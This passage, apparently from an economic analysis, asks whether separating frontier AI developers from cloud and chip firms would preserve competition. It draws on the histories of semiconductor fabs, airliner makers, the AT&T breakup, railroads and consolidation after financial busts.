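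Separation could also change who buys developers that run out of money. In 2024 Microsoft made a deal with the start-up Inflection, and Amazon made one with Adept, both much like Google's deal with Character.AI. Microsoft paid Inflection $650 million for a license. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models played an important part in all three deals. Under separation, a cloud company would have no model business for a start-up's team to join.

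Separation would rule out cloud and chip companies as buyers of a failing model developer, leaving other model developers and application companies. US merger law sometimes lets a company buy a failing competitor if the competitor has looked for a less harmful buyer and found none. With fewer possible buyers, this condition would be easier to meet, and a leading developer would be more likely to be allowed to absorb a weaker one.

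## Industries that were separated and what happened next

The semiconductor, aircraft and telephone industries were all separated into layers, by choice or by law. In semiconductors and aircraft, a separated layer with costs like those of AI model development shrank to two or three companies at the frontier. In long-distance telephone service, a company with 90 percent of the market lost most of its share. The number of firms depended less on separation itself than on whether the cost of keeping up grew faster than the market, how easily competitors could copy the leader, and which mergers the authorities allowed.

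### Semiconductors

In the early 1980s, large chip companies usually designed chips and made them in their own plants, called fabs. *From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere?* reports that a leading fab cost about $200 million in 1983 and well over $20 billion in the early 2020s, an increase of about 12 percent a year. No law required design and manufacturing to be separated. Start-ups avoided the cost of a fab by designing chips and paying other companies to make them, and about 250 of these "fabless" firms appeared in Silicon Valley between 1985 and 1994. Standardized design tools helped by making it easier to hand a design to another company's plant, according to ICLE, a law and economics research group.

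Established companies resisted at first. Jerry Sanders, a co-founder of the chipmaker AMD, said in 1991 that "real men have fabs". AMD later came close to bankruptcy, and by 2009 it had spun off all its plants.

Separation made it easy to become a chip designer, but not to compete with the best one. Design firms multiplied, and their share of the industry's revenue rose from 7.6 percent in 2000 to about a third in 2020. On a narrower measure that counts only integrated circuits, it rose from 24 percent in 2010 to 50 percent in 2024, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report June 2025* (2025). China alone had 3,901 chip design companies in 2025, up from 3,626 a year earlier. Their average revenue was about $30 million, and TechNode (2025) considers too many of them too small. But designing a chip for the most advanced process of 2020 cost more than $540 million, and Nvidia still dominates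 AI chips.

Chip manufacturing, by contrast, became more concentrated. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* counts 25 manufacturers with a leading-edge fab in 2002–2003 and four by 2014–2016: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries, which had taken over AMD's plants. GlobalFoundries then gave up on the next generation. Only the other three still compete in the most advanced logic chips, according to Claire Troadec of the research firm Yole Group. The starting number depends on the definition. SVMI's *Regaining The Edge In U.S. Chip Manufacturing* cites an estimate that 18 companies could make the most advanced chips of 2001.

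Rising costs explain much of the decline in the number of manufacturers. The cost of a leading fab, including the development of its manufacturing process, grew by about 13 percent a year, while the chip market grew by 5 percent. At those rates, over 14 years the cost grows 5.5-fold and the market doubles, so a fab costs 2.8 times as much relative to the market. If profit margins had stayed the same, the market could have supported about nine of the original 25 manufacturers.

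The number fell to four, so something else must have contributed, and separation itself is a likely cause. TSMC sells no chips of its own, so competing designers can all use its plants, and it can spread the cost of a new plant over all their orders. A company such as AMD could spread the cost only over its own chips. Because TSMC existed, a company could also give up manufacturing and stay in business as a designer.

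*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* calculated that, if the trends continued, the market would have room for only one leading manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. This was meant to show that the trends could not continue, but TSMC has come fairly close to that position. It made well over 85 percent of the most advanced chips in 2022. Its share of all contract manufacturing, which includes older chips but not those Intel makes for itself, rose from 64.4 percent in 2024 to 69.9 percent in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan. In the second quarter of 2026 it reached 72.5 percent, and Samsung was second with 5.9 percent (TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026)).

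AI developers also face rapidly rising fixed costs, but their market has grown much faster than the chip market did. OpenAI's R&D cost more than its revenue in 2025, and its R&D compute took about 60 percent of revenue in 2026. Fixed costs have therefore shrunk relative to demand, whereas in chipmaking they grew. If AI revenue growth slowed to 5 percent a year while research budgets kept rising by 13 percent, AI would resemble chipmaking much more closely.

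AI developers are also easier to copy than chipmakers, because a competitor can learn a lot from a leading model's answers but cannot learn how to make a chip by buying one. On the other hand, a fab's limited output leaves some demand for a second manufacturer, while a developer can run the same model on as many computers as it can rent.

Chip design software may be a better comparison than chipmaking, because its main cost, like that of frontier AI, is research. According to Yeung and colleagues, three companies had 75 percent of that market in 2021, and its suppliers spend over 35 percent of revenue on R&D. Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its revenue on R&D in the first half of 2026. The software market shows that an industry can concentrate without expensive factories.

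### Aircraft and airlines

In the early 1930s one American group, United Aircraft and Transport, owned Boeing, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and United Air Lines. When Boeing introduced its 247 airliner in 1933, it reserved the first 60 for United. TWA, a competing airline, did not want to wait, so it asked other manufacturers for an alternative. Douglas designed one, and a later version, the DC-3, carried most American airline passengers by the end of the decade. Boeing's favoritism had helped create its strongest competitor before Congress broke up the group.

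After a scandal over government mail contracts, the Air Mail Act of 1934 barred airlines that carried mail from holding stakes in aircraft manufacturers. The large airlines depended on mail, so the groups that owned both airlines and manufacturers had to break up. United Aircraft and Transport split into Boeing, United Air Lines and United Aircraft, which kept Pratt & Whitney.

After the Second World War, five American companies were selling large airliners: Boeing, Douglas, Lockheed, Convair and Martin. Each new generation of aircraft cost more to develop. Boeing spent about $16 million on the prototype of its first jet airliner in the early 1950s, while Airbus spent well over $10 billion developing the A380, which entered service in 2007. The real increase was very large, even though prices rose roughly eightfold in between and a prototype is only part of the cost of developing an airliner.

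A company could fail by misjudging one generation of aircraft. Martin left the market in the 1950s, and Convair built only 102 of its jets and took one of the largest losses in American business up to that time. In the early 1970s Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas both introduced three-engine wide-body airliners for much the same customers. Lockheed built 250 and announced in 1981 that it would stop production. Developing the engine for Lockheed's plane had already bankrupted Rolls-Royce in 1971, and the British government took the company over. Today Rolls-Royce, Pratt & Whitney and General Electric supply nearly all engines for large airliners, some through joint ventures.

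Mergers removed companies that rising costs had already weakened. Douglas was short of money when it merged with McDonnell in 1967. Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, which left Boeing and Airbus as the remaining competitors for airliner orders. The US Federal Trade Commission allowed the purchase because it thought McDonnell Douglas was no longer a serious competitor for those orders.

Airbus shows that entry was possible, but it needed loans from European governments and took decades to overtake Boeing. Its first airliner entered service in 1974, and it first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. Canada's Bombardier developed a smaller airliner, the C Series, but gave Airbus control of the program in 2018 for a token price. China's state-owned COMAC put its C919 into service in 2023, mainly with Chinese airlines.

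The 1934 law probably did not cause the duopoly that emerged more than sixty years later, but it did not prevent it either. The pattern fits Sutton's theory, since airlines wanted better aircraft and manufacturers spent more and more to supply them.

The comparison with AI is weaker partly because aircraft manufacturers learn from production. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed per plane fell by about 20 percent each time total output doubled. At that rate, a manufacturer that has built 400 planes needs 64 percent as much labor for the next one as a manufacturer that has built 100. AI models do not become cheaper to run just because they have answered many questions.

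An airliner also takes years to develop and may stay on sale for decades, so a failed design can ruin its manufacturer. An AI developer can replace a disappointing model within months if it still has money. AI companies may therefore survive individual mistakes better, but they have much less time to earn back the cost of a successful model.

### The breakup of AT&T

Until 1984, AT&T provided most local and long-distance telephone service in the United States and made much of the equipment. To settle an antitrust case, it agreed to give up its local networks. Seven regional companies took over the local monopolies, while AT&T kept long distance and manufacturing, which were open to competition (*Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum*). The regional companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms and could not offer most long-distance service themselves.

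AT&T's share of long distance then fell for two decades.

| Year | AT&T's share | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 90% | |
| 1987 | About 80% | MCI 10%, US Sprint 6%, over 500 others 4% |
| 1990 | Over 70% | No close rival |
| 1997 | Just under 50% | MCI WorldCom and Sprint about a third together |
| 2005 | About 20% | |

The 1984 and 1997 figures come from the US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 1999). The other figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *FCC Asked to Ease Grip on AT&T Long-Distance Rates*, Shepherd and Graniere (1990) and the Heritage Foundation's *Ma Bell's Retirement*, and may not all measure the market in the same way.

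The long-distance telephone market was concentrated even at its most competitive. Its HHI fell from at least 8,100 in 1984 to between 3,000 and 3,600 in 1997, depending on how MCI WorldCom and Sprint divided their combined third of the market. Today, a market with an HHI above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

Regulation gave the newcomers some protection by preventing AT&T from freely matching or undercutting their prices. Shepherd expected AT&T's share to fall more slowly, or even recover, once the FCC relaxed these restraints. The FCC did relax them, but AT&T kept losing customers. By then, MCI and Sprint had built their own national fiber networks, as RCR Wireless News' *The 1983 breakup of the Bell System* describes. They could carry calls about as well as AT&T could, and they did not need to develop a better service every year to stay in the market.

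Mergers had reduced the seven regional companies to four by 2000: SBC, Verizon, BellSouth and Qwest (Mackinac Center). SBC bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, then bought BellSouth in 2006, which left three. Qwest's successor, Lumen, still runs local telephone networks, although it sold its consumer fiber business to AT&T in 2026 (*Breakup of the Bell System*). RCR Wireless News therefore oversimplifies slightly when it reports that all seven have ended up in AT&T and Verizon.

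These mergers reduced competition less than one might expect from the drop in the number of companies, because the regional companies mostly served different places. A household in Chicago had one local telephone company both before and after SBC bought Ameritech in 1999. AI developers sell to the same customers everywhere, so a merger of two leading developers would immediately leave those customers with fewer choices.

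The separation did not last. A 1996 law allowed the regional companies to enter long distance once they had opened their local networks to competitors. Meanwhile, mobile phones and internet calls made a separate long-distance service less useful. According to Brookings, a research institution, this combination of technology and competition led the long-distance companies to sell themselves to SBC and Verizon. Verizon bought MCI in 2006.

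The first ten or fifteen years of this case are the most relevant to AI. Equal access to local networks let more companies compete in long distance, and equal access to computing could similarly help smaller AI developers. But long-distance service changed slowly, while an AI developer that matches today's best model has to match a better one a few months later.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Separated layer | Cost of keeping up | Copying the leader | Role of mergers | Result |
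|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chipmaking | Outgrew the market | Very hard | Small, as many firms simply stopped | From 25 manufacturers to 3 |
| Large airliners | Rose with each generation | Hard | Removed weakened firms | From 5 American manufacturers to Boeing, with Airbus as its main rival |
| Long-distance calls | Fairly stable | Easy once a network existed | Later absorbed the whole layer | AT&T fell from 90% to under 50% in 13 years |
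| Regional telephone service | Little direct rivalry | Not the main obstacle | Decisive | From 7 companies to 3 |

Merger policy mattered most where companies could have survived separately. The seven regional telephone companies were profitable monopolies, and if the authorities had refused every merger, there would probably still be about seven. In 2000 the US Justice Department sued to stop WorldCom from buying Sprint, and Sprint remained a separate competitor for another twenty years. But blocking mergers would not have saved most of the 25 chipmakers, because they could not afford the next plant. A strict merger rule can likewise keep two financially healthy AI developers separate, but an unprofitable developer would still need money for its next model.

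How much easy copying helps followers depends on how fast the leader improves. AI followers are only a few months behind, much closer than most aircraft or chip manufacturers ever were to the best in their industries. But a year's lag, which hardly mattered in telephones, can mean selling an AI model at a small fraction of the leader's price.

These industries also concentrated slowly. Chipmaking took about 14 years to go from 25 firms to four, and the airliner industry took half a century to concentrate. The number of AI developers in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how many there will be when growth slows.

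### Railroads with falling construction costs

In all these cases, entrants faced a fixed cost that was stable or rising. Goldstein and Salib instead imagine that the cost of laying railroad track in the nineteenth century had halved every eight months. If the first company had spent $100 million on a line (an invented figure), a competitor could have built the same line for about $35 million a year later, $12.5 million after two years and $4.4 million after three. Goldstein and Salib accept that the second line would be wasteful in a sense, since the first could carry all the traffic. But the waste would soon be so small that slightly better or merely different service would justify it.

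This is a good argument that no company could charge high prices for an old line for long. It works less well for frontier AI, because a railroad line offers much the same service for decades, while leading AI developers keep replacing their models. Suppose the first railroad built a faster line every year, each costing three times as much as the last. Competitors could cheaply copy last year's line and use it to carry coal, which doesn't need to arrive quickly. But passengers who wanted the fastest train could choose only among the companies that could afford to build this year's line, possibly just one.

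Falling costs also give every railroad a reason to wait, because the same line would cost half as much eight months later. A company would build immediately only if being first were worth more than the saving. The leading AI companies evidently think it is, which suggests they expect to earn a good deal before others catch up.

Goldstein and Salib cite Narechania's examples of trucks taking business from railroads and mobile phones becoming a substitute for landlines. In both cases the competition came from a different technology rather than a cheaper copy of the old one. A new way to build AI models without frontier budgets could likewise take business from today's leaders, but such competition can take decades to arrive. Railroads had dominated long-distance freight for decades before trucks became serious competitors in the 1920s.

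### Consolidation after a financial bust

The railroad industry became concentrated partly because railroads ran out of money. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler warns that a similar bust in AI could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

The United States had three booms and busts in railroad construction between 1869 and 1896. In the largest, spending peaked at $400 million a year, nearly 5 percent of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). Financiers then reorganized and combined many of the bankrupt companies. J.P. Morgan's syndicate, for example, merged several of them into the Southern Railway. Kshirsagar writes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's railroad mileage by the early 1900s. The telephone industry also consolidated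 after the dot-com crash, when WorldCom went bankrupt and Level 3 bought the assets of several failed competitors.

Merger policy could limit this. In 1904 the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Northern Securities, a holding company that had combined the main railroads of the northwestern United States. But the court acted more than two years after the company was created, and by then most of the other groups already existed. That delay supports Wheeler's view that regulators should act before a bust.

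AI developers could be vulnerable in a bust because their bills would stay fixed while their revenue fell. In November 2026 Anthropic had to spend $70 billion on existing contracts within twelve months, and its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year. If a bust cut that revenue by a third, to $54 billion, the contracts alone would cost more than the company took in. Anthropic could cover the gap for a while with the $79 billion from its stock market listing. A developer that had not raised money before the bust might have to sell itself to one that had.

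Separation would change which companies could survive a bust. Fortune notes that investors long took comfort that large technology companies were funding much of the AI boom from their own profits. Kshirsagar expects only companies with that kind of income, such as Google and Microsoft, to keep buying new chips after a bust. In a separated industry, a model developer would have no cloud or chip business to support it through a bad year. It would also have fewer possible buyers, since a profitable cloud company could not take it over.

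A bust could also help newcomers by making computing cheap. Fiber cables from the 1990s stayed useful for decades after the companies that laid them failed. Kshirsagar doubts that AI chips would do the same, because he gives them useful lives of only one to three years and thinks two-year-old chips would be nearly worthless in a crash. He may be too pessimistic, since GPU rental prices rose by about 30 percent in 2026, but that was during a shortage, and old chips would lose value much faster if new ones were plentiful.

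Buildings and power connections last longer than chips. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy cheap assets and use them to support the next phase of growth. If those buyers rented capacity to anyone who could pay, entry would cost less than it does now. A newcomer would still have to raise money before the cheap chips became obsolete, when many investors had recently lost money on AI.
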